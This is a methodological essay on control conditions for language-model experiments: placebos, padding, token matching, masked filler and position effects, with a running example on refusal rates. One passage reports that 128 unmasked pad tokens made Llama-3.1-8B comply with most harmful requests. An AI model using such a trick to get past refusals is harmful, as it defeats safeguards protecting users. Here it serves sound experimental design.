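Odds fit the way a model computes probabilities. If a model chose between two first words, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer, adding 0.7 to the score of the refusal word would double the odds of refusal, whatever they were before. The probability would rise by about 5 points from 5 percent and by about 17 from 50 percent. The same increase in score can therefore produce an interaction in percentage points when the starting probabilities differ. Real refusal rates average over many requests with different starting probabilities, so they follow this pattern only roughly.

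Percentage points are more useful to someone who runs a service and wants to know how many more users will get a refusal. The experimenter should choose the main scale before seeing the results and report the rates for all four conditions, so that readers can calculate the other measures.

Some interactions don't depend on the scale. If the burglary content increased refusals in short prompts and reduced them in long ones, the effects would have opposite signs on every scale that keeps the rates in the same order. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes the same point about genes that raise a trait in one environment and lower it in another.

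### Placebo text

Neutral filler may match the burglary transcript in length but not in form. The transcript has two speakers, questions and replies, and any of these could affect the model. A placebo text resembles the target text in length and form but lacks the content under test. Here it could be a 4,000-token transcript of a conversation about gardening.

Placebos come from medicine, where they control for the effects of receiving any treatment at all. Porter and Velez (2022), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, found that researchers use placebos inconsistently in survey experiments. They recommend averaging over many placebo texts when nobody knows which side effects a placebo has to match. In two studies from 2026, comparison with a placebo showed that the obvious explanation of a result was wrong.

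Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026), in *Right Tool, Right Job*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on about 92 million words of French. They then gave it English test questions with and without a list of French–English word pairs in front. The prompts with word pairs also asked for the answer in French, while the prompts without them asked for it in English. In this comparison, the word pairs appeared to raise accuracy on three tasks by 5 to 9 points, as if the model were using the translations. Most of the gain disappeared when every condition used the French answer format.

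| Text before the question | Average accuracy | Gain over no text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.80% | |
| Relevant French–English pairs | 46.10% | +2.33 points |
| Unrelated French–English pairs | 46.40% | +2.60 points |
| English words paired with themselves | 45.40% | +1.60 points |

The unrelated pairs helped as much as the relevant ones, so the translations can't explain the small remaining gain, which may not reflect better understanding. On one task, accuracy was 54.0 percent in all four conditions, as would happen if the model gave the same answer to every question. On another, 62 percent of the correct answers are "yes" but the model scored 45.2 percent without added text, so anything that made it say "yes" more often would probably have raised its score.

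The placebo matched the number of word pairs, but the study doesn't report matching their token length or word frequency. It gives no margins of error for these figures. When Wasserman and Beauchemin retrained the model on the same sentences in a different order, its score on a closely related test changed by 4.9 points. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that this model used the translations. Because the model performed near chance, the result also doesn't show whether a more capable model would use them.

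A common way to get better answers from a model is to show it several candidate solutions and have it produce a final one. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, tested this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 60 competition mathematics problems. When all four candidates were wrong, the model answered correctly 15.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.7 percent when it solved the same problems from scratch. The obvious explanation is that wrong solutions to a problem mislead the model about that problem.

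The placebo replaced the candidates with solutions to other problems, chosen to be close in word count. In a new run, the model scored 29.1 percent from scratch, 17.3 percent with wrong solutions to the same problem and 12.7 percent with the unrelated solutions. The total loss divides into two contrasts:

- Unrelated solutions against no solutions: −16.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from −24.1 to −9.1.
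- Wrong solutions to the same problem against unrelated solutions: +4.5 points, with an interval from −1.8 to +11.8.

Unrelated solutions produced a loss at least as large as the original one. Relevance may have helped slightly, although the second interval includes zero. The model also seems to have copied from the placebo, because 104 of its 192 wrong answers in that condition matched an answer shown for a different problem.

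This placebo was less well matched than its length suggests. Compared with solving from scratch, it changed the instructions, added thousands of tokens and displayed four answers, so the 16.4 points are still the combined effect of several changes. The prompt also presented the unrelated solutions as candidates for the current problem, a mismatch that neither of the other conditions had.

Prompt length doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Accuracy in the original run was still only 18.6 percent with a short prompt that showed the model the four wrong answers without the solutions. The amount of work the model did may matter too. It wrote about 1,700 tokens on average with wrong candidates and 8,300 without them, a much larger reduction than Rodionov and colleagues saw after Shakespeare text.

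A placebo can also account for only part of an effect, and the choice of placebo can then determine whether the remainder is statistically significant. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) had ten models write descriptions of themselves, then measured how much each model's choices changed from its usual ones after it read its own description. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, the average similarity fell from 0.979 to 0.918. It fell to 0.954 after about 500 words on ocean currents and to 0.943 after a similar amount of prose about everyday scenes, so unrelated text produced roughly half of the shift.

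The self-descriptions had a significantly larger effect than the ocean text, but their effect was not significantly larger than that of the everyday scenes. If the ocean text had been the only placebo, the evidence for a special effect of self-description would have looked stronger than it was. Babu and colleagues point out that neither placebo matched the self-descriptions' first-person voice, directives or refusal policies.

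### The conditions each claim needs

The table lists the fewest conditions needed to answer each question about the burglary transcript. Each claim holds only for the model, requests and texts in the experiment. The table omits a rewording baseline, which compares an edit with a paraphrase of similar size, because it addresses a different question.

| Question | Minimum conditions | Claim that the contrast supports |
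|---|---|---|
| Does adding the transcript change refusals? | Bare request; full transcript | Adding this transcript changes refusals, for whatever reason |
| Does padding change refusals? | Bare request; 4,000 tokens of neutral filler | This amount of this filler changes refusals |
| Does the transcript do more than filler of the same length? | Neutral filler; full transcript | Something about the transcript other than its length matters, possibly its form |
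| Does the burglary content matter? | Full transcript; placebo transcript of the same length and form | The burglary content matters, along with anything else the placebo fails to match |
| Does the content matter in a short prompt? | 200-token summary; 200-token placebo | The content, as the summary words it, matters without a long context |
| Does length matter when the burglary content is present? | 200-token summary; the same summary with 3,800 tokens of neutral filler | This padding changes refusals even when the content stays the same |
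| Does the content matter more in long prompts? | Summary and placebo, each with and without the same long filler | The content effect differs between the two lengths, on the stated scale |
| Does the result hold beyond one pair of texts? | Several burglary transcripts; several placebo transcripts | The average content effect over texts of these kinds is above or below zero |

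## Choosing the padding for a length control

The burglary experiment needs 4,000 tokens of neutral filler. Blank space, random words or a chapter of a novel can all match the transcript's length, but each has its own side effects.

### What each kind of padding adds by accident

| Padding | What it holds constant | What it adds by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | The words and facts in the prompt | A long blank stretch, which is rare in ordinary text |
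| One repeated sentence | The facts, apart from those in that sentence | Heavy repetition, which the model may continue or treat as emphasis |
| Random tokens | The facts | Word fragments that resemble corrupted text |
| Random words or numbers | The facts, because a bare list states none | A list with no purpose, whose items may resemble the answer |
| Unrelated prose | The facts that bear on the question | A topic, a language, a style and chance matches with the question |
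| A second copy of the target text | The topic, vocabulary and style of the target text | A second dose of the content under test |
| Masked filler | All the text the model can attend to | A jump in the position numbers |

Unrelated prose has the advantage of resembling ordinary text, but the number of documents it is divided into can affect the results. *More Documents, Same Length* (2025) reports a test that varied the number of documents while holding constant the length of the context and the position of the relevant information. More documents reduced the performance of most models, by up to 20 percent, though Qwen2.5 was hardly affected. This suggests that padding with 4,000 tokens from one novel is a different treatment from padding with 4,000 tokens from twenty news stories.

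A second copy of the target text is the least neutral padding in the table. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* includes a task where the model must give the 25th name in a list of 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 21.3 percent right when the prompt appeared once and 97.3 percent when it appeared twice. Repetition can also make a claim more persuasive. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) shows cases where repeating an assertion in the context changed the model's answer. Two copies of the burglary transcript would therefore test the effect of more burglary content as well as a longer prompt.

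New material of the same kind as the target text causes a similar problem. *Does doubling a user profile change the effect of an instruction*, a forum post from 2026, describes an experiment that doubled each user's profile of saved memories (the notes a chatbot keeps about a user between conversations) by adding one new memory for every existing one. On 200 questions that test whether a model gives in to a user's mistaken beliefs, GPT-5.2 failed 58 percent of the time with the original profiles and 50 percent with the doubled ones. The post acknowledges that the new memories also added content and changed the positions of the old ones. A third version, with neutral text of the same length in place of the new memories, would have helped to show whether length played any part. With 200 questions, the 8-point difference could also be partly due to chance.

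### Matching length in tokens

Padding should have the same number of tokens as the target text, as counted by the model's tokenizer. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, followed this rule for 17 kinds of filler, including counting sequences, lists of animals and random tokens, trimming every sequence to about the same number of tokens for each model.

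Counting anything other than tokens can give unequal lengths. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, measured their filler by the number of dots, numbers or letters. In their prompts a dot with its space is one token, but the number 5 is two, so a hundred numbers make a longer prompt than a hundred dots. Many tokenizers also merge a run of spaces into a single token, so 4,000 spaces can be far fewer than 4,000 tokens.

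The following procedure avoids most of these errors:

1. Assemble the complete prompt with the target text, including the formatting tokens, and count its tokens. For a model that is available only through a provider's interface, use the input count that normally comes back with each answer.
2. Replace the target text with the padding and count the whole prompt again. Adding up separate counts for the pieces can be slightly wrong, because characters on either side of a join may merge into one token.
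3. Trim or extend the padding until the totals match, and end it at the end of a sentence. A mismatch of ten tokens in 4,000 is too small to matter, while half a word just before the question might not be.
4. Repeat this for every model and every padding, and publish the counts.

When an experiment uses several models, the padding should match the transcript's length separately for each model, even though the models will then receive slightly different amounts of filler text. Giving every model identical padding leaves a difference in length between the padding and the transcript within each model's comparison.

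### Essay, whitespace and masked filler between evidence and question

The best-known evidence that length alone does harm comes from experiments that Du and colleagues published in October 2025. They used four tasks: VarSum, which asks for the sum of several variables; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects; and HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. Their main models were an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

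The first condition put essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham between the evidence and the question. For MMLU, the model read a question, then the essays, then the answer options. The second condition replaced the essays with whitespace to reduce distraction. The third used masked filler, so the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, but their position numbers remained far apart.

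The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of each padding relative to an unpadded baseline from the same set of runs. The baselines differed between sets by up to 6 points for Mistral on GSM8K and by 2 points or less elsewhere. The table includes only the baseline from the essay runs.

| Model and task | Accuracy without padding | Essays | Whitespace | Masked filler |
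|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 |
| Mistral, VarSum | 68.0% | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6% | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1% | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8% | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 |

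Du and colleagues also checked whether the models could still retrieve the evidence. In a separate run, they prompted the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word before answering, and counted only exact copies. On VarSum with 30,000 tokens of essays, Mistral recited 99 percent of the problems correctly but solved only 2 percent. This is strong evidence that the model could retrieve the problem but failed to use it. The check gives weaker evidence on MMLU, where Mistral's recitation rate fell from 97.4 to 68.5 percent.

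The recitation check is also limited because it shows only that the model can find the evidence when told to recite it, which doesn't prove that the model found it in the runs where it only had to solve the problem. When Du and colleagues made reciting part of the method, Mistral first copied out the relevant text, then solved the problem from its copy in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5 to 66.7 percent.

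Masked filler can't distract the model with its content, but masking probably does some harm of its own. On GSM8K, Llama lost 19.6 points with masked filler and only 12.3 with the essays. If length alone caused the loss with masked filler, the essays should have done at least as much harm, because they added the same length plus a distraction.

Du and colleagues also tested three commercial models, using only whitespace as padding. GPT-4o lost nothing on VarSum and at most 8.5 points on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained between 6 and 9 points on GSM8K. The results for Claude are unreliable. The table gives it identical figures for VarSum and HumanEval, including the baseline of 90.2 percent, which is almost certainly a copying error. The table also labels the model Claude 3.5, while the text says Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's MMLU score falls from 82.2 to 14.6 percent, below the 25 percent or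 so expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that Claude often didn't answer in the expected form, so the drop looks more like a formatting failure than lost knowledge.

### Why masked filler is a poor length control

Liu repeated the masked condition in November 2026 and added a comparison that Du and colleagues had not run, in which the same filler stayed visible. In the retrieval task, each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a request for the code. The filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The sentence containing the code was in the same place in the masked and visible versions.

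With 32,000 tokens of visible filler, the model Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 96 to 99 percent of the questions correctly, depending on the filler. Even random numbers did no noticeable harm, although the answer was also a number. Masking the same filler lowered accuracy to 48 to 54 percent. The difference was 46 points for the random numbers, and length can't explain it because the evidence and the question had the same position numbers in both conditions.

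A masked prompt is equivalent to a short prompt with a jump in its position numbers. After confirming this, Liu made the masked prompts for the MMLU test by deleting the filler and moving the later position numbers forward. In the meeting room example, the sentence about room 214 would occupy roughly positions 1 to 8, and the question would start at about position 4,009, with nothing visible in between. In ordinary training text, two passages 4,000 positions apart have 4,000 tokens between them that the model can attend to. Training never prepared the model for the gap in the masked prompt, so an error may be a reaction to unfamiliar input.

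Accuracy on the retrieval task fell as the gap grew, from 93 percent with 8,000 tokens of masked numbers to 52 percent with 32,000. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because no model in the study was trained on prompts with gaps to see whether the harm went away. The size of the harm also depends on the model. Masking 32,000 tokens typically cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's probability of the correct answer to 30 percent of its value in the short prompt, while for the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, masking typically left that probability at 67 to 90 percent of its short-prompt value.

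In Liu's tests, visible filler hurt OLMo-2-1B, another small model, whose accuracy fell to 91 percent with only 2,048 tokens of neutral text.

### Three sizes for one length effect

Liu also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU with about 4,096 tokens of padding. Every row of this table shows how much the added length reduces accuracy.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Apparent length effect |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 59.1% | |
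| Visible neutral text | 57.5% | −1.6 points |
| Masked filler | 53.9% | −5.2 points |
| Visible whitespace | 36.0% | −23.1 points |

An experimenter who padded with whitespace would report a length effect fourteen times as large as the effect reported by one who used neutral text. Guessing scores about 25 percent, so the whitespace removed roughly two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. The neutral text may have had no effect. If this test used 1,000 questions per condition, as the larger MMLU test did, the standard error of a difference is at most about 2.2 points.

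Whitespace did not cause this harm at 2,048 tokens. Researchers who ran a pilot study at that length would have judged whitespace neutral, and would then have found a large effect in a main study at twice the length.

These results weaken Du and colleagues' explanation but not their measurements. The loss under masking replicated, with Qwen2.5-7B losing between 11.3 and 17.7 points on MMLU when given 7,500 or more masked tokens. But no condition used visible neutral text at those lengths, so we can't tell how much of that loss came from the position gap. The retrieval results come from one artificial task and models of at most 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the models most people use.

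The claim that length alone hurts performance is strongest for reasoning tasks. Neither study put visible neutral text into VarSum, GSM8K or HumanEval, and Du and colleagues found losses even when the whitespace came before the evidence, leaving the evidence next to the question. Results from retrieval may not apply to reasoning, because a reasoning problem uses the evidence repeatedly. A model that takes each of ten steps correctly 98 percent of the time gets the whole problem right about 82 percent of the time, so an error rate too small to notice in retrieval could matter in reasoning. Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning. Testing this would require running the reasoning tasks with 30,000 tokens of several kinds of visible neutral text.

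### Eight paddings in a test with 100 options

Running a length control with several paddings shows how much the result depends on the choice of padding. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) tested five models on finding the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error among up to 100 options. Accuracy fell steeply as the number of options grew, but the prompt also got longer, from about 260 tokens with 4 options to about 2,400 with 100 in the easier of the test's two versions.

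To check whether length was responsible, they added four kinds of irrelevant text, each either before or after the main prompt, for eight paddings in total. The table shows results for three of the models in the easier version with 100 options. Each entry is the change in accuracy, in points, for the worse of the two placements.

| Padding | Tokens added | Gemini 3 Pro | EXAONE 4.0 | HyperCLOVA X Think |
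|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean prose on astronomy | 2,620 | +0.1 | −5.0 | −9.4 |
| English prose on astronomy | 1,954 | +0.1 | −19.1 | −48.2 |
| Symbols | 2,382 | 0.0 | −5.2 | −15.5 |
| Meaningless Korean list | 1,626 | 0.0 | −6.8 | −1.9 |

The English text lowered the accuracy of HyperCLOVA X Think, a model from the Korean company Naver, far more than the Korean text on the same subject, even though the English text was shorter. This is probably because the rest of the prompt was in Korean. Placement may matter too. Accuracy fell from 80.0 to 31.8 percent with the English text in its worse position, but was 64.9 percent in a separate breakdown for the same text, presumably in the other position.

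Lee and Son conclude that most of the fall in accuracy at 100 options comes from the difficulty of telling similar sentences apart, not from length. The evidence is good for some models. In the harder version, EXAONE's accuracy fell from 81.2 percent with 4 options to 14.0 percent with 100, while padding never lowered it by more than 2.8 points. The evidence is poor for HyperCLOVA X Think in the easier version, where the extra options lowered accuracy by 19 points and padding with irrelevant English text could lower it by 48.

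The paddings also differed in length by up to about 1,000 tokens, as counted by an OpenAI tokenizer that none of the five models uses, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the kind of padding from the effect of its amount. The published figures are also for padding added to prompts that already had 100 options. The most direct test of the length explanation is to pad a prompt with 4 options to the length of the one with 100. The study also padded prompts with 4 options, but it shows those results only in a graph.

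The study's main summary is the range, the largest change in accuracy minus the smallest, which doesn't show whether padding raised or lowered accuracy. In the harder version, all eight paddings raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, but its range of 6.3 points could suggest moderate fragility. The finding that all eight raised accuracy is also uncertain, because the study gives the model's unpadded accuracy as 85.7 percent in one table and 82.7 percent in another.

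### Pad tokens left unmasked by mistake

Software can also add unintended padding. To process several prompts at once, programs that run open models fill the shorter prompts to the length of the longest with a special pad token. The programs should mask these tokens, but if the masking fails, for example because the code omits the attention mask, the model processes them as part of the prompt.

Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, tested the effects of this mistake by putting up to 128 unmasked pad tokens in front of prompts for ten models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Answers from Llama-2-7B became markedly worse with 4 pad tokens and incoherent with 16. The Gemma models were barely affected and sometimes scored higher.

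The effect on refusals is especially relevant to the burglary experiment. Llama-3.1-8B refused most of 200 harmful requests when there were fewer than 32 pad tokens, but complied with 77.5 percent when there were 128. If an experimenter runs short and long prompts in the same batch and the masking fails, the short prompts get thousands of pad tokens and the long ones get none. This could make the model refuse less often in the short condition, and it would look as if longer contexts caused more refusals.

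Researchers can check for this error by running a few short prompts alone, then again in a batch with long ones, and comparing the model's next-token probabilities. These should match apart from small rounding differences. The error is separate from the masked filler in the experiments above, where the position numbers count the hidden tokens. In correctly masked batches, the numbering normally starts at the first real token, so the padding leaves no gap.

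### Filler that improves accuracy

Padding can also help a model. The model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and at tokens after the question, that computation can use the question. Even a row of dots there may therefore let the model do more work on the problem before it answers.

Brauer and colleagues tested this by putting filler between the question and the answer and having the models answer without written reasoning. On questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54 to about 72 percent with 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31 to 61 percent for DeepSeek V3 and from 18 to 36 percent for Kimi K2, another large open model. Scrambled sequences of numbers or letters helped less, by about 10 points on the questions about facts. Filler placed before the question gave no benefit.

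The size and even the direction of the effect depend on the filler. Baherwani and colleagues tested their 17 kinds on the same 1,000 multiplication problems with Qwen3-235B. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered accuracy when the prompt contained no worked examples, but raised it when there were ten examples with the same filler. Across three tasks and 13 models, the largest gain was 13 points. With Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals, fruits or colors reduced multiplication accuracy from about 90 percent to almost zero, because the model stopped using the short answer format and wrote long outputs.

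The gains may have causes other than extra computation. In one test of multiplication without examples, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from drawing on any earlier text, so the model couldn't use those tokens to work on the question, but the gain remained. In that case the filler may have helped by changing how the model distributed its attention or by changing the positions of other tokens.

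Smaller models show equally mixed results. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports tests of periods, line breaks and pad tokens as filler on multiple-choice questions. More than 64 pad tokens severely reduced the accuracy of every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which has no pad token and received its end-of-text token instead. Even with 256 of these tokens, it did better than with no filler. For the small model SmolLM, periods worked best on MMLU, and line breaks worked best on a set of science questions.

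Filler after the question doesn't reliably help even the same model. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* padded the prompt with periods to check that the benefit of a second copy didn't come from the added length. The periods gave no improvement in the models tested, which included DeepSeek V3. But the padding ended with an instruction to ignore the periods and answer the question above, and the repeated prompt had no such instruction, so the two differed in more than their content. The tasks also differed from those of Brauer and colleagues, and the prompts had no examples showing the model how to answer after filler.

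A padding effect near zero can therefore hide two opposite effects, a loss from length and a gain from extra computation. Placing the padding before the question makes the gain less likely. The gains above come from models that had to answer immediately. A model that can write out its reasoning can get extra computation that way, so filler may help it less.

### Using several paddings and reporting their range

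No padding is neutral for every model and task, so an experiment should use at least three kinds of visible padding with different likely side effects and report the result for each. Unrelated prose in the language of the prompt, a list of random words and a repeated sentence make a reasonable set. Whitespace is worth adding as a fourth because it did the most harm in the MMLU test and earlier studies have relied on it. All the paddings should have the same number of tokens and go in the same place.

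The experimenter should choose the fillers before seeing any results from the main experiment. Otherwise, it is easy to keep the filler that produces the expected result and call the others unsuitable. Masked filler and second copies of the target text test different things, so the range of results across fillers should exclude theirs.

In the invented burglary experiment, the model refused 20 percent of the bare requests and 45 percent after the full transcript. With four kinds of filler instead of one, the results might be:

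| 4,000 tokens of filler | Refusals | Padding effect | Transcript compared with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prose | 28% | +8 points | +17 points |
| Random words | 26% | +6 | +19 |
| Repeated sentence | 31% | +11 | +14 |
| Whitespace | 36% | +16 | +9 |

The experimenter can say that the transcript increased refusals by 9 to 19 points more than filler of the same length. The direction of the effect doesn't depend on the choice of filler, but its size does. A study that used only unrelated prose as filler would have reported 17 points, with a margin of error that accounted for the sampling of requests but not the choice of filler.

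If the transcript had raised refusals compared with prose but lowered them compared with whitespace, the experiment wouldn't support a general claim that the transcript has an effect beyond that of its length. The experimenter could still report each comparison and name the filler, for example "more refusals than after unrelated prose". A claim about length itself would likewise require every kind of filler to change refusals in the same direction.

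Some of the spread between fillers is due to chance. With 500 requests per condition and a refusal rate near 28 percent, each rate has a standard error of about 2 points. If the samples were independent, the rates for four equally harmful fillers would typically differ by about 4 points from lowest to highest. The 10-point spread in the table is well beyond that. Each padding effect also needs its own confidence interval, because the range across the chosen fillers doesn't measure sampling error.

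An average over the fillers is a useful summary, in line with what Porter and Velez recommend for placebos, but it should appear beside the results for each filler, because if two fillers are harmless and one is very harmful, the average doesn't describe any of them.

Two further checks take little extra work. One is to count the answers that the scoring software can't parse under each padding, since errors from a filler that breaks the answer format can be mistaken for a length effect. The other is to run each filler at about 50 tokens as well as at full length, because *The Intrusion Pathway* found that the harm from irrelevant text stopped growing at about that point. If 50 tokens of random words raise refusals as much as 4,000 do, the increase comes from the presence of random words, not the length of the prompt.

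## Holding position fixed while length changes

All the paddings in a length control should go in the same place, but "the same place" has several meanings when prompts differ in length. We can write the length of a prompt as

$$L = b + e + g + q$$

where $b$ is the number of tokens before the evidence, $e$ is the length of the evidence, $g$ is the gap between the evidence and the question, and $q$ is the length of the question. An experimenter who reports that the evidence stayed in the same position could mean:

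- the same absolute place, $b$, counted from the start of the prompt
- the same relative depth, $b/(b+g)$, which is the share of the surrounding text that comes before the evidence
- the same distance to the question, $g$

The evidence and the question stay the same length, so $L$ can grow only if $b$, $g$ or both grow. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt has 50 tokens of evidence in the middle, a 50-token question and 900 tokens of other text. The experimenter adds 8,000 tokens of padding.

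| Prompt | Before the evidence, $b$ | Gap, $g$ | Relative depth | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, $L$ = 1,000 | 450 | 450 | 50% | |
| $L$ = 9,000, padding before the evidence | 8,450 | 450 | 95% | Distance to the question |
| $L$ = 9,000, padding between evidence and question | 450 | 8,450 | 5% | Absolute place |
| $L$ = 9,000, half the padding on each side | 4,450 | 4,450 | 50% | Relative depth |

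At most two of the three measures can stay fixed as length changes, and only when the evidence is at one end of the surrounding text. If the evidence comes first, its absolute position and relative depth are zero at every length, and its distance to the question grows by the full increase in length. If it comes right before the question, its distance stays at zero and its relative depth at 100 percent, and its absolute position grows by the full increase.

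### Why no placement isolates length

This arithmetic limits what we can learn from any experiment with ordinary prompts. Suppose, as a simplification, that each token of padding changes accuracy by $\lambda$ because the prompt is longer, by a further $\alpha$ if it pushes the evidence away from the start, and by a further $\beta$ if it pushes the evidence away from the question. Padding before the evidence then has an effect of $\lambda + \alpha$ per token, and padding after it has an effect of $\lambda + \beta$. Padding split equally between the two sides has the average of these effects, and no placement gives $\lambda$ by itself.

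For example, suppose that adding 8,000 tokens before the evidence lowers accuracy by 4 points, and adding them after it lowers accuracy by 10. Distance to the question then lowers accuracy by 6 points more than distance from the start does. Length itself could lower accuracy by 4 points, if distance from the start has no effect, or by zero, if distance from the start lowers it by 4 points and distance to the question by 10. Both explanations fit the data equally well. Demographers have the same difficulty separating the effects of age, calendar year and year of birth, because any two of these determine the third.

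Researchers who claim to vary length "with position held fixed" therefore have to state which measure of position they fixed and that another one changed. The difference between the two placements, $\alpha - \beta$, is a pure position effect because both prompts have the same length.

### How models encode position

Distance and absolute place can act separately because they affect different parts of the computation. Many models use rotary position encoding. Before the model compares two tokens to compute an attention score, it rotates the vector that represents each token by an angle proportional to its position number. If the current token has the vector $u$ and position $m$, and an earlier token has the vector $v$ and position $n$, the score before scaling is

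$$s = u^{\top} R_{n-m}\, v$$

where $R_{n-m}$ is a rotation that depends only on the difference between the two positions. Adding 8,000 tokens before both the evidence and the question leaves this difference unchanged. Adding them between the two does not.

Absolute position can still matter, because padding before the evidence can change the evidence's vectors and competes with it for attention. Training matters too. Du and colleagues connect the harm they found in long prompts to earlier work that identifies the uneven range of positions in the training data as a cause.

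Rotary encoding can't fully explain why models do poorly on evidence in the middle of a prompt. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) calls it the root cause because it tends to lower the scores of distant tokens. But if distance were all that mattered, models would do worst with evidence at the very start, and they often do well with it. The training data can also change the pattern without any change to the architecture. *LongCrafter* (2026) reports a test of a Qwen2.5-7B model with the relevant document at five different positions among 20. When the model was trained on one data set, its accuracy fell to about 40 percent as the document moved later. When it was trained on another, its accuracy stayed nearly perfect at every position.

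Some newer models have no position numbers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, a successor to Kimi K2, replace ordinary attention with a running summary of fixed size. Older information fades from the summary as new tokens arrive, and this fading gives the model its information about order. A position effect measured on a model with rotary encoding may not carry over to such a model.

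### "Lost in the Middle" and current models

*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, made position effects widely known. The researchers gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document while keeping the number of documents the same. Accuracy was high when the document came first or last and lower in between, forming a U-shaped curve. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle.

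*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a reanalysis of the same data that kept the relevant document first and compared sets of 10, 20 and 30 documents. Accuracy hardly changed, although the prompt and the distance from the relevant document to the question both grew about threefold. The reanalysis covers one model, and its position comparison uses only 40 questions. The length comparison also kept the document where accuracy was highest, so it doesn't show how length affects accuracy when the document is in the middle.

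Current models show a much smaller version of the U shape. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated the design with 20 documents, five positions and 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst position was 6.8 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. The gaps were often larger in other languages, for example 9.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B in Spanish and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Two DeepSeek models had flatter profiles when they reasoned before answering.

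The smallest of these gaps may be due to chance. With 500 questions and an accuracy of, for example, 70 percent, each position's figure has a standard error of about 2 points. If five equally good positions each had their own questions, the best and worst would typically differ by 4 or 5 points. The study used the same questions at every position, which reduces the expected gap, but a 2-point gap is still weak evidence of a position effect. The study also picked the 19 other documents at random from the same data set, so they were easier to tell apart from the evidence than near misses would have been.

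The effects are much larger when the surrounding text resembles the task. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied position, filler and length together, after finding that none of 11 popular long-context benchmarks did so for reasoning tasks. They put a school mathematics problem at the end of the prompt or in the middle, with 50 problems per condition. At 64,000 tokens, with solved problems as filler, three of four newer models did about as well with the problem in the middle as at the end, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 32 points lower. With unsolved problems as filler, all four scored between 16 and 56 points lower with the problem in the middle, depending on the model and the length.

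This design moved the whole task, including the question, so a problem in the middle had other problems after it, and the models may have answered the wrong one. In the five older models also tested, 76 percent of wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22 percent at the end. With news and encyclopedia text as filler at 8,000 tokens, these five models did about equally well in both places. Zhang and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate position from distraction by unanswered questions. Each accuracy figure also has a margin of error of up to 14 points either way, because each condition had 50 problems.

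The position effect can change with length. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts that filled between 6 and 100 percent of a model's context window, with the evidence placed first, in the middle or last. The dip in the middle was strongest in prompts that filled up to half of the window. In longer prompts, the advantage of the first position shrank, and results improved as the evidence moved closer to the end. This may explain why studies that used up to 6,000 tokens found the dip while one that used about 100,000 didn't.

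Their measure of the dip adds the two ends' advantages over the middle, but is set to zero unless both ends outperform the middle. It can't be negative, so chance alone produces a positive average. The finding still matters for length controls, because keeping the evidence at the start of every prompt doesn't guarantee that the start is equally favorable at every length.

When a question needs several pieces of evidence, the distance between the pieces can also vary. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (2024) reports that commercial models and larger open models performed fairly well when the whole group of pieces moved. Performance shifted by 20 to 30 percent when the pieces went from side by side to evenly spread through the prompt.

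### Whitespace before the evidence

Du and colleagues tried to rule out distance between the evidence and the question as the cause of the loss in long prompts. In one condition, they put up to 30,000 tokens of whitespace before the evidence, which left the evidence next to the question. Accuracy still fell, by up to 17 points for Mistral and up to 20 for Llama. The largest loss for each model was greater when they put the same amount of whitespace between the evidence and the question.

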